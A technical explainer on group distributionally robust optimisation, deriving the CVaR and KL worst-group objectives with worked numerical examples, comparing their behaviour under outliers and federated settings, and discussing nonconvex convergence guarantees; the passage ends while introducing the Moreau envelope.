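# Group distributionally robust optimisation: the CVaR and KL objectives and their convergence guarantees

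## What group distributionally robust optimisation is and why it targets the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a method for training machine learning models on data that fall into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals or text on different topics. Training adjusts a model's parameters, written w, to lower its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. One reason to do this is that the groups may appear in different proportions once the model is in use. Another is that a model with a good average loss can still make very poor predictions for a minority.

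The textbook name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example counts equally, so every group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that hospital A supplies 95% of the patients in a training set and hospital B supplies 5%, and that two candidate models have these losses:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average at 95% A, 5% B | Average at 50% A, 50% B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
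| Model 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

ERM selects model 1 because its average loss is 0.27, compared with 0.31 for model 2. Hospital B's loss of 1.6 adds only 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08 to model 1's average. If the two hospitals later send equal numbers of patients, that average rises to 0.90, more than three times what the developers measured, although neither the model nor the patients at either hospital have changed. Model 2 has the lower average loss once B's share exceeds one twelfth.

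Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from their training data, an ERM classifier that detects toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on its worst group.

### The worst-case problem and its guarantee

Let N be the number of groups and ℓ_i(w) the group loss, meaning the model's expected loss on an example from group i. Give each group a weight p_i, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the simplex, written Δ. ERM fixes the weights at the groups' shares of the training data. Group DRO leaves them open and minimises the loss under the worst choice:

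min over w of [ max over p in Δ of Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) ]

For a given model, the maximum of Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) over p is the worst-group loss, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term and putting all the weight on the worst group reaches it. With no further limit on p, the problem is therefore the same as minimising the worst-group loss, which is how *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) states it. Model 1 scores 1.6 on this objective and model 2 scores 0.5. Lowering the worst group's loss often raises the loss on other groups, so the minimum tends to occur where several groups tie for the highest loss.

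A model's worst-group loss bounds its average loss at deployment. Suppose that a share q_i of the cases at deployment comes from group i. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the loss on the mixture is Σ q_i ℓ_i(w), which by the same inequality is at most the worst-group loss. The bound holds for every mixture, so nobody has to know q in advance. Model 2's average loss never exceeds 0.5, whatever the balance between the hospitals, but choosing it adds 0.04 to the average loss if the balance stays at 95 to 5.

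The argument needs that linearity. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that it does not cover losses defined as a ratio of two expectations. For some other quantities, such as the variance of the loss, the conclusion is false. If every patient at A has loss 0.2 and every patient at B has loss 0.5, the variance is zero within each hospital but positive in any mixture of the two.

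The bound also concerns expected losses, but training uses only samples. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a low worst-group loss on the training set may not carry over to new examples from the same group, and small groups are the easiest to overfit.

### Shifts outside the guarantee

A group absent from training has no ℓ_i(w) in the maximum, so the bound does not cover it unless its distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes the covered region as the convex hull of the training distributions, which is the set of all their mixtures. Its method lets some weights go negative to reach distributions outside the hull.

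There is little reason to expect group DRO to help on unseen groups, and the benchmark results are consistent with this. In WILDS, group DRO reached 68.4% accuracy on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, against 70.3% for ERM, a difference well inside the spread between repeated runs. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations it did clearly worse, scoring 23.9 against 31.0 on a measure that counts every species equally. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) gives similar figures for PACS, a set of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. After training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth, group DRO averaged 84.4% and ERM 85.5%. On the toxic comments in WILDS, where the test groups also occur in training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

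The guarantee also does not cover changes within a group. If hospital B buys a new scanner, the loss on its patients can rise above anything measured in training even though the group proportions stay the same. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address this by surrounding each group's distribution with a ball of nearby distributions and taking the worst case inside each ball as well as over the mixtures. This adds a third level of optimisation.

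Finally, the standard method needs a group label on every training example, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also counts group labels on the validation data as a requirement. The model does not take the label as input when it makes a prediction.

### Why groups and not single examples

Distributionally robust optimisation is older than its group form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In general, the maximum is taken over a set of probability distributions called the ambiguity set. A common choice of set is a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training data.

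The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one way to measure that distance. For two weight vectors q and p, it is Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i), which is zero when q and p are equal and grows as q puts more weight where p has little. If p puts equal weight on two groups, the divergence is about 0.37 for q = (0.9, 0.1) and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when q puts all its weight on one group.

A KL ball around the training data allows the weight of each example to vary separately. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that a ball wide enough to contain the shifts that matter may also contain shifts that could never happen. A narrower ball may miss relevant shifts.

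In classification, example-level DRO can also lead back to ordinary training, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* The simplest case is the 0-1 loss, which is one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer. The worst reweighting shifts as much weight from correct examples to mistakes as the ball allows, so for a given ball the worst-case error rate depends only on the original error rate. With a KL radius of 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of about 38%, and 10% becomes about 50%. The ranking of the models stays the same until the worst case reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is the one with the fewest errors on the training distribution.

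Hu and colleagues have two further results for the smoother losses that people train on in practice. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, for a family of losses that includes the usual cross-entropy, the robust problem again has a solution that makes the optimal predictions for the training distribution. With finite data and a model that outputs a single number, any stationary point of the robust problem (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. A steeper loss may help in regression, because the training loss there is also the loss that matters at test time, but in classification it mostly adds sensitivity to outliers.

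To fix this, they assumed that data fall into categories, that the distribution inside each category stays fixed, and that only the category proportions shift. The worst case can then no longer put extra weight on individual misclassified examples. In an experiment on census income data, with the two income classes as the groups and a KL limit on how far their proportions could move, the worst-case error was 30.4% under ERM, 30.4% under example-level DRO and 19.1% under the grouped version. Ordinary error rose from 15.3% under ERM to 18.7% under the grouped version. The grouped version showed no such gain on a satellite image dataset, where its error was 39.6% and ERM's was 39.5%.

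Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and newswire made up the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

One possible fix was conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the loss over a worst-off fraction of the data. It failed badly when applied to single sentences, with perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences in a corpus are often garbled. Oren and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics and took the worst case over topic proportions. They capped each topic's weight at its training share divided by a constant α. At α = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the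 corpus can rise to at most 50%. Their full method recovered 5.5 of the lost points.

News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so news topics always have the highest raw loss, even when the model has nothing left to learn about them. To correct for this, Oren and colleagues subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how unpredictable its text is. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, make a similar correction for patients who have had different medical tests. A group with uninformative tests has a high loss under any model, so they compare groups by excess loss, the gap between a group's loss and an estimate of the best loss attainable for it. Differences in difficulty between groups are a serious problem for the plain worst-group objective, but most algorithms in the literature still use it.

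### Gradient steps, on one machine and across clients

Gradient descent trains a neural network by taking small steps in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. The gradient at weights w is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing it on the whole dataset is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a few random examples at each step. For an average loss, this estimate is noisy but correct on average.

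When one group's loss is strictly the highest, the gradient of the worst-group loss is the gradient of that group's loss alone. Computing it requires identifying the worst group, which is difficult with only a few examples per group because they give rough estimates of the group losses. The largest of these noisy estimates is also, on average, higher than the largest true loss.

How much one can prove about such training depends on whether the loss is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so the group DRO objective is convex when the group losses are. Neural network losses are nonconvex, so they may have many local minima, as well as saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

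Sagawa and colleagues proved that with convex losses, under mild conditions, there are fixed weights for which the group DRO solution is a minimiser of the weighted training loss. This can fail when losses are nonconvex. They gave an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

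A further difficulty arises when the groups cannot share their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for phones, whose owners' messages and photographs should stay on the device. The participants, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Their algorithm, FedAvg, works in communication rounds:

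1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client takes several SGD steps on its own data. These are the local steps.
3. The clients send back their models, and the server averages them, weighting each by the client's number of examples.

FedAvg uses local steps because communication is slow compared with computation on the device. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging gradients at every step. Averaging whole models can produce a poor model when the loss is nonconvex. Averaging two digit-recognition networks trained from different random parameters gave a poor network, while averaging two trained from the same starting point gave a network better than either. FedAvg starts all clients in a round from the same parameters.

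FedAvg still minimises the average loss over all the data. If the hospitals in the table were its two clients, it would weight them 95 to 5 and favour model 1, as ERM does. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead treat each client as a group and maximise over the client weights, with either a cap on each weight (the CVaR objective) or a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights. This makes local steps awkward because a client can compute its own loss without contacting anyone, but the weight on that loss depends on the losses of all the other clients.

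## The CVaR and KL objectives, derived and compared

The plain worst-group objective lets all the weight fall on a single group. Guo and Yang restrain it by subtracting a term that depends on the weights:

min over w of [ max over p in Δ of Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) − λφ(p) ]

The function φ penalises undesirable weight vectors p, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The CVaR and KL objectives come from two choices of φ. For both, the best p for a fixed model has an exact formula, and substituting it leaves an ordinary minimisation over w, with at most one extra number to learn. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) makes this substitution for weights on single examples, where p would be as long as the dataset and updating it would take a lot of computation. With only a few groups, p is short, and the substitution is useful mainly in federated learning.

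In the derivations below, we hold the model fixed and write ℓ_i for ℓ_i(w). The running example has five groups with losses 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, which average 0.68.

### CVaR as a cap on the weights

For the CVaR objective, φ(p) is zero if every weight is at most 1/K and infinite otherwise, so the value of λ makes no difference. The problem is to maximise Σ p_i ℓ_i subject to 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1/K and Σ p_i = 1.

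Suppose K is a whole number. If one of the K groups with the highest losses has a weight below 1/K, some weight must lie on a group outside those K. Moving that weight to the higher-loss group never lowers the sum. The sum is therefore largest when each of the K worst groups has weight 1/K, and it then equals the mean of the K largest losses. With K = 2, the example gives (0.9 + 1.6)/2 = 1.25.

K can also be fractional. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the general greedy rule, in which the worst group gets weight up to its cap, then the next worst does, and the last group gets whatever weight remains. If K = 2.5, the cap is 0.4, so the three worst groups get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the objective is 1.08.

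Finding the K worst groups means ranking all N losses. The alternative is to introduce a threshold s:

mean of the K largest losses = min over s of [ s + (1/K) Σ (ℓ_i − s)_+ ]

Here (x)_+ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. To prove the formula, take any s and any p that respects the cap. Because the weights sum to one,

Σ p_i ℓ_i = s + Σ p_i (ℓ_i − s) ≤ s + (1/K) Σ (ℓ_i − s)_+

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the other weights to 1/K can only increase the sum. Every s therefore gives an upper bound on the CVaR objective. If s lies between the Kth and the (K+1)th largest loss, only the K worst groups can have losses above s, so the right-hand side is s plus the mean excess of their losses over s, which equals the mean of the K largest losses. In the example, s = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 1.1) = 1.25, while s = 0.3 and s = 1.0 both give 1.30.

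*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) derives the same kind of formula using Lagrangian duality. There, s is the multiplier for the constraint that the weights sum to one, and the cap on the weights produces the (x)_+.

The formula comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted to choose investment portfolios with a low average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. The usual measure was value at risk, the level that losses stay below with a chosen probability, but value at risk is hard to optimise. Minimising their formula over s gives both the average loss in the worst cases and the value at risk, which is the smallest s that attains the minimum.

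They assumed for simplicity that losses have a continuous distribution, which a list of N group losses does not have. The difference matters in the example, where three of the five losses are 0.4 or less, so the value at risk at the 60% level is 0.4. Averaging all the losses at or above 0.4 gives 0.97, whereas the two worst groups average 1.25. Rockafellar and Uryasev extended the theory to discrete distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). The threshold formula does not require a continuous distribution, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes and as the proof above shows for a finite list.

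Training can minimise over w and s together. If the group losses are convex in w, the objective is jointly convex in w and s. With neural networks it is no longer convex, but joint minimisation still has the same solutions in w as the original problem. When no group's loss equals the threshold s, the gradient with respect to w is 1/K times the sum of the gradients of the groups whose losses exceed s. The derivative with respect to s is one minus the number of such groups divided by K, so gradient descent raises s when there are more than K of them and lowers it when there are fewer. Guo and Yang multiply the whole objective by K/N, which changes its value but not its minimisers.

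### KL as a penalty on unequal weights

For the KL objective, φ(p) = Σ p_i log(N p_i). This is the KL divergence of p from equal weights, and its maximum is log N.

One substitution solves the inner problem. Let Z = Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ) and define weights q_i = exp(ℓ_i/λ)/Z, which are positive and sum to one. Taking logarithms gives ℓ_i = λ log q_i + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

Σ p_i ℓ_i − λ Σ p_i log(N p_i) = λ log(Z/N) − λ Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

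The last sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The maximum therefore occurs at p = q and nowhere else, and the objective becomes

F_λ = λ log( (1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ) )

This is the scaled log-sum-exp function. Differentiating it gives Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i, so every group contributes to the gradient, with weight q_i proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ). If one group's loss exceeds another's by λ, its weight is e ≈ 2.72 times as large.

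How close is F_λ to the worst-group loss? Write M for the largest ℓ_i. The sum Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ) is at least its largest term, exp(M/λ), and at most N times that term. Dividing by N, taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

M − λ log N ≤ F_λ ≤ M

F_λ is also at least the mean of the losses, because equal weights carry no penalty.

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the weight formula in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*. They pre-trained a speech model on four prediction tasks, each with its own randomly generated set of target codes, and treated the tasks as groups. Their algorithm adjusts p by gradient ascent and projects it back onto the simplex, without using the formula. At one iteration the four losses were 3.4055, 3.4789, 3.4152 and 3.5800, and the weights were 0.2338, 0.2517, 0.2361 and 0.2784. The formula at λ = 1, which makes the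 weights proportional to exp(ℓ_i), gives the same values to within 0.0001.

### The running example and the limiting cases

With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, the two objectives weight the example as follows:

| Group loss | Equal weights | CVaR, K = 2 | KL, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
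| Weighted loss | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.285 |
| Objective | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.989 |

The objective values in the last row are not comparable, because the KL value already has a penalty of about 0.297 subtracted. KL at this λ is slightly more pessimistic than CVaR with K = 2, since its weighted loss is slightly higher. The KL value lies between 1.6 − 0.5 × log 5 ≈ 0.795 and 1.6, by the bounds above.

Both objectives range from the worst-group loss to the equal-weight average. In the CVaR objective, K = 1 gives the worst-group loss because the cap on each weight is then one, which no weight can exceed. K = N gives the average because it forces every weight to be 1/N. As λ goes to zero, the two bounds on F_λ converge to the worst-group loss, so F_λ does too. As λ grows, the penalty for departing from equal weights increases and F_λ approaches the average.

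The equal-weight average equals ERM only if the groups have equal shares of the data. In the earlier two-hospital example, equal weighting selects model 2, whereas ERM selects model 1. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a KL penalty to stop the weights collapsing onto one of four scanning centres, and describes a large penalty as recovering ERM.

The objectives also behave differently near the equal-weight average. For large λ, expanding the exponential gives F_λ ≈ mean + variance/(2λ), with both taken over the group losses. At λ = 5 this gives 0.707, and the exact value is 0.708. Gotoh and colleagues prove a related result for small KL balls, in which the worst case is roughly the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. By their analysis, when K is slightly below N, the increase in the CVaR objective depends by contrast only on the gap between the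 mean and the smallest loss. In the example, setting K = 4 drops the group with loss 0.2 and averages the other four, giving 0.80. The groups with losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 each gain as much weight as the group with loss 1.6.

A mixture of the mean and CVaR avoids this. With K = 2 and the mean and CVaR mixed equally, the two worst groups get weight 0.35 each and the other three get 0.10 each. Gotoh and colleagues show that the sensitivity of this mixture is the gap between CVaR and the mean, which depends on the upper tail of the losses.

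### A KL penalty compared with a KL constraint

A constraint sets a fixed limit on how far the weights can move from equality. Write u for the equal weights and ρ for the limit. The worst case inside the limit is

max over p with KL(p‖u) ≤ ρ of Σ p_i ℓ_i = min over λ > 0 of [ F_λ + λρ ]

This quantity is called the entropic value at risk in finance. One direction of the equality follows from the definition of F_λ, since any p with KL(p‖u) ≤ ρ satisfies Σ p_i ℓ_i ≤ F_λ + λ KL(p‖u) ≤ F_λ + λρ. The other direction follows from convex duality. In the penalised problem, λ is fixed in advance. In the constrained problem, ρ is fixed and λ depends on the losses.

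In *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) solve the constrained problem for weights on individual examples by training λ alongside w. They keep λ above a small positive floor so that the objective stays smooth. They count the automatic choice of λ as an advantage of the constraint, though someone must still choose ρ.

For one fixed model, a penalty and a constraint can give identical weights. At λ = 0.5 the weights in the example have a KL divergence of 0.59 from equality, so a constraint with ρ = 0.59 reproduces them. *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) notes that the radius ρ that matches a given λ depends on the decision, which here is the model. The two can therefore give very different weights when the model changes. If the fifth group's loss rises to 3.0 and λ stays at 0.5,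 the divergence rises to 1.45, close to the maximum of log 5 ≈ 1.61. If ρ stays at 0.59 instead, λ rises to about 1.1 and the weights barely change.

### Outliers and malicious clients

Guo and Yang warn that CVaR can be sensitive to outliers and to attacks by malicious clients. They recommend KL, the softer regulariser, when robustness to either is important. To test this on the example, suppose that corrupt labels raise the fifth group's loss from 1.6 to 3.0 while the other losses stay the same.

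| Objective | Fifth group's weight at loss 1.6 | At loss 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, K = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CVaR, K = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, K = 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| KL constraint, ρ = 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With K = 2, CVaR is much safer against the corrupt group than KL with λ = 0.5. The two give that group about equal weight at λ = 1.8, and KL gives it less at λ = 5. The claim that KL is safer is true for K = 1, where CVaR gives the worst group all the weight, but not in general. For any fixed λ, the KL weight of a group approaches one as its loss grows, whereas CVaR never gives a group more than 1/K. A KL constraint with ρ below log N also caps the weight below one.

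Work on tilted losses supports this reading. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies the function (1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(tℓ_i)), which is the KL objective with t = 1/λ, and finds that positive t magnifies outliers and negative t suppresses them. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same split for groups, with negative t for robustness to outlier groups and positive t for fairness between groups. The robustness results in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) are also for negative t. Group DRO always uses a positive t, because a negative t would take weight away from the groups with the highest losses. A group's loss can be high because its labels are corrupt or because the model serves it badly, and neither objective distinguishes these cases, since both use only the loss.

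KL may still be preferable when several clients collude. Suppose that two malicious clients each report a loss of 1.7 and three honest ones have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6. CVaR with K = 2 gives all its weight to the attackers and none to the honest client at 1.6, although its loss is only 0.1 lower. KL with λ = 0.5 gives that client a weight of 0.28. This protection weakens if the attackers report larger losses. If both report 3.0, the honest client's KL weight falls to 0.03.

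A cap on the weight limits the factor in front of a client's gradient, but a malicious client can still send a gradient of any size. When K is below N, CVaR also gives a corrupt group at the top of the ranking more weight than equal weighting would.

### Why CVaR has kinks and KL does not

For any fixed p, Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) is smooth in w if the group losses are. The objective can have a kink only because the maximising p changes with w. When a single p attains the maximum, the gradient of the objective is Σ p_i ∇ℓ_i(w) at that p.

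Under CVaR the maximising p can jump. In the example, suppose a change in the model raises the third loss from 0.4 and lowers the fourth from 0.9 until they cross. With K = 2, the gradient then switches from (∇ℓ_4 + ∇ℓ_5)/2 to (∇ℓ_3 + ∇ℓ_5)/2. At the crossing, any split of the remaining weight between groups 3 and 4 attains the maximum, and the objective generally has no gradient. Training tends to run into such ties, so convergence guarantees for CVaR use a weaker notion of a stationary point. The threshold form has the same problem because (x)_+ has a kink at zero.

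The KL penalty prevents the jump. The second derivative of −λ p_i log(N p_i) with respect to p_i is −λ/p_i, which is at most −λ because no weight exceeds one. The inner problem is therefore strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Only one p attains the maximum, and a small change in the losses moves it only slightly. In the crossing above, the KL weights of groups 3 and 4 change gradually as one overtakes the other.

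Li and colleagues give the matrix of second derivatives. In the notation used here it is

Σ q_i ∇²ℓ_i + (1/λ) Σ q_i (∇ℓ_i − ∇F_λ)(∇ℓ_i − ∇F_λ)ᵀ

The first term averages the curvature of the group losses. The second is the weighted covariance of the group gradients divided by λ, so it is large when those gradients point in different directions. A smaller λ brings F_λ closer to the worst-group loss but also increases its curvature, which worsens the convergence bounds.

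### Choosing K and λ

The cap 1/K can be read as the largest share of future cases that any one group will make up. If no group exceeds that share, the CVaR objective is an upper bound on the model's average loss at deployment. Someone who is confident that no hospital will supply more than half the patients can therefore use K = 2 and doesn't need the extra protection of K = 1.

The KL objective gives a bound for every mixture of groups. For future shares q, the average loss is at most F_λ + λ KL(q‖u), where the second term grows as q moves further from equal shares. If 80% of cases come from the fifth group in the example and 5% from each of the others, this bound is 1.40 and the true average is 1.37. The CVaR value of 1.25 does not bound the average here, because 80% exceeds the cap of one half on each group's share.

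A small K also slows training. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) describes CVaR as an adversarially reweighted average in which no outcome can count more than 1/τ times its original weight, where τ is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. For groups, τ is K/N, so the factor is N/K. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, find the same factor in a convergence bound for federated learning with convex losses. Their objective gives CVaR weight γ and the mean weight 1 − γ, and the bound on the error after T steps is proportional to κ/√T, where κ = (1 − γ) + γ/τ. Pure CVaR over the worst tenth has κ = 10, so reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many steps as for the mean. A half-and-half mixture has κ = 5.5 and takes about 30 times as many. These figures are only a guide for whole groups, because *FEDERAGE* applies CVaR to the losses of small batches drawn from the clients,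 and an upper bound may overstate the real slowdown.

λ is harder to set because it is in the same units as the loss. If training cuts all five losses in the example by a factor of ten, the worst group's KL weight at λ = 0.5 falls from 0.68 to 0.24. The CVaR weights do not change, and neither do those of a KL constraint with fixed ρ. One could choose λ from the bounds on F_λ: to stay within 0.1 of the worst-group loss with five groups, λ must be at most 0.1/log 5 ≈ 0.06. That helps only if the worst-group loss is really the target.

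The results of Khan and colleagues suggest that an intermediate λ can work better. They fine-tuned their speech models on five languages and measured the word error rate, the number of word errors as a percentage of the words spoken. Averaged over the languages, it was 9.1% at λ = 0, 8.6% at 0.5, 8.4% at 1.0 and 8.6% at 1.5. Equal weights, the limit of large λ, gave 8.9%, so concentrating on the hardest task (λ = 0) was worse than not reweighting. The weights quoted earlier, which match λ = 1, stay between 0.23 and 0.28, so the best setting may have reweighted the tasks only mildly. Since the groups were prediction tasks on the same recordings, the result is weak evidence of which λ suits hospitals or demographic groups.

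When nothing is known about future shares, Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a range of set sizes and plotting average cost against sensitivity to shifts. For group DRO this would mean training with several values of K or λ and comparing the average loss with the worst-group loss on validation data. The plot shows how much average performance is lost for each further gain in the worst groups. If even a small gain requires a large loss in average performance, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the system itself. In their inventory example, contracts for returning unsold stock improve the trade-off. A comparable change here might be to collect more data from a hospital whose patients the model serves badly.

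## What a convergence guarantee says when the loss is not convex

When a loss is convex, a convergence theorem can bound how far the trained model's loss is above the minimum. Neural networks do not allow such a bound in general. As Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, finding even an approximate global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general, as is testing whether a point is a local minimum. In group DRO, the worst group weights for a fixed model are easy to compute, but *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) points out that minimising a worst-case loss of this kind over the model is still NP-hard in general. Theorems for nonconvex losses therefore guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or an approximation to one.

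### Stationary points of a smooth objective

A function F is L-smooth if moving w by a distance d changes ∇F(w) by at most L × d. For such a function, w is an ε-stationary point if ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε.

Gradient descent must eventually reach a point where the gradient norm is at most ε. If ∇F is Lipschitz with constant L, a step of size 1/L lowers F by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L), so every step taken while the gradient norm exceeds ε lowers F by more than ε²/(2L). If F starts Δ above its lowest value, there can be at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps, a bound that quadruples when ε is halved.

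SGD has only noisy gradients and needs more steps, of order ε⁻⁴. Arjevani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this order across all L-smooth functions that start at most Δ above their lowest value, if its gradient estimates are correct on average and have variance at most σ². In the worst case, it needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ estimates, so halving ε multiplies this bound by 16. Roughly, the algorithm must take LΔ/ε² steps, and each step needs σ²/ε² samples to tell a gradient of size ε from the noise. In their proof, an algorithm has to discover a long chain of coordinates one at a time, and each noisy gradient reveals the next one only with a probability of order ε²/σ².

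Group DRO with a single group is ordinary training, so this bound applies to group DRO algorithms too. It is a useful baseline for published rates, which are often far above it. Guo and Yang list federated algorithms whose sample complexity ranges from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻¹⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that range is 10⁴ to 10¹⁶ samples.

The exponent can fall to three under the stronger assumption that a small change in the model changes the sampled gradients only slightly on average. An algorithm can then compute the same sample's gradient at two successive models and use the difference to cancel noise. Arjevani and colleagues proved that ε⁻³ is optimal under this assumption.

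If the group losses are L-smooth and their gradients have norm at most G, the formula for the second derivatives in the previous section gives the KL objective a smoothness constant of at most L + G²/λ. Therefore, λ affects the constants in these bounds but not the power of ε.

### Kinks and nearly stationary points

The CVaR objective needs a different definition of an approximate stationary point, because its slope can stay large near a minimum. Suppose a model has one parameter x, and two groups have losses 1 + x and 1 − x when x is near zero. The worst-group loss is then 1 + |x|, which has its minimum at x = 0, where the groups tie. Its slope is 1 or −1 at every other x in this range, however close x is to the minimum.

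The function has no gradient at the kink, but it does have subgradients. For a convex function, these are the slopes of lines that touch the graph at that point and never rise above it. For |x| at zero, they are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A point of a nonsmooth function is ε-stationary if it has a subgradient of norm at most ε. For ε below 1, the only ε-stationary point of |x| is therefore x = 0, and gradient steps of a fixed size will usually jump back and forth across it. More generally, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) note in *Complexity of finding near-stationary points of convex functions stochastically* that no efficient method using only function values and subgradients can find ε-stationary points of nonsmooth functions, even convex ones.

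The usual remedy is to accept any nearly ε-stationary point, meaning a point w for which some w′ within distance ε has a subgradient of norm at most ε. In the example, every x between −ε and ε qualifies.

Without further assumptions about the loss, even getting close to a nearly flat point can take too many steps. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) constructs functions of bounded slope whose stationary region lies at the end of a narrow channel. On these functions, an algorithm that learns about the function only near the points it visits will almost certainly stay a fixed distance away from every nearly flat point, unless its number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

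A function f is L-weakly convex if f(w) + (L/2)‖w‖² is convex. The added quadratic can cancel downward curvature of up to L, but it cannot remove an upward-pointing kink, so weak convexity rules out functions such as −|x|.

The CVaR objective is weakly convex when the group losses are L-smooth. The curvature of each loss is then never below −L, so Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) + (L/2)‖w‖² is convex for every choice of weights. The maximum over the weights is therefore also convex, and it equals the CVaR objective plus (L/2)‖w‖². *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) gives the general result for maxima. The threshold form is also weakly convex in w and s together, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) give the argument in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*.

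However, many neural networks do not have smooth group losses. The ReLU activation, max(0, t), has a kink, and multiplying it by a negative weight makes the kink point upwards. Kornowski and Shamir give −max(0, x) as an example from deep learning that violates most of the usual structural assumptions. Strictly speaking, theorems that assume smooth group losses do not cover ReLU networks.

### The Moreau envelope

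To prove convergence one needs a quantity that shrinks gradually as w approaches a stationary point. The slope of |x| does not, because it stays at 1 until it suddenly has the option of being zero. The Moreau envelope is a smoothed copy of f that supplies such a quantity:

f_μ(w) = min over v of [ f(v) + ‖v − w‖²/(2μ) ]

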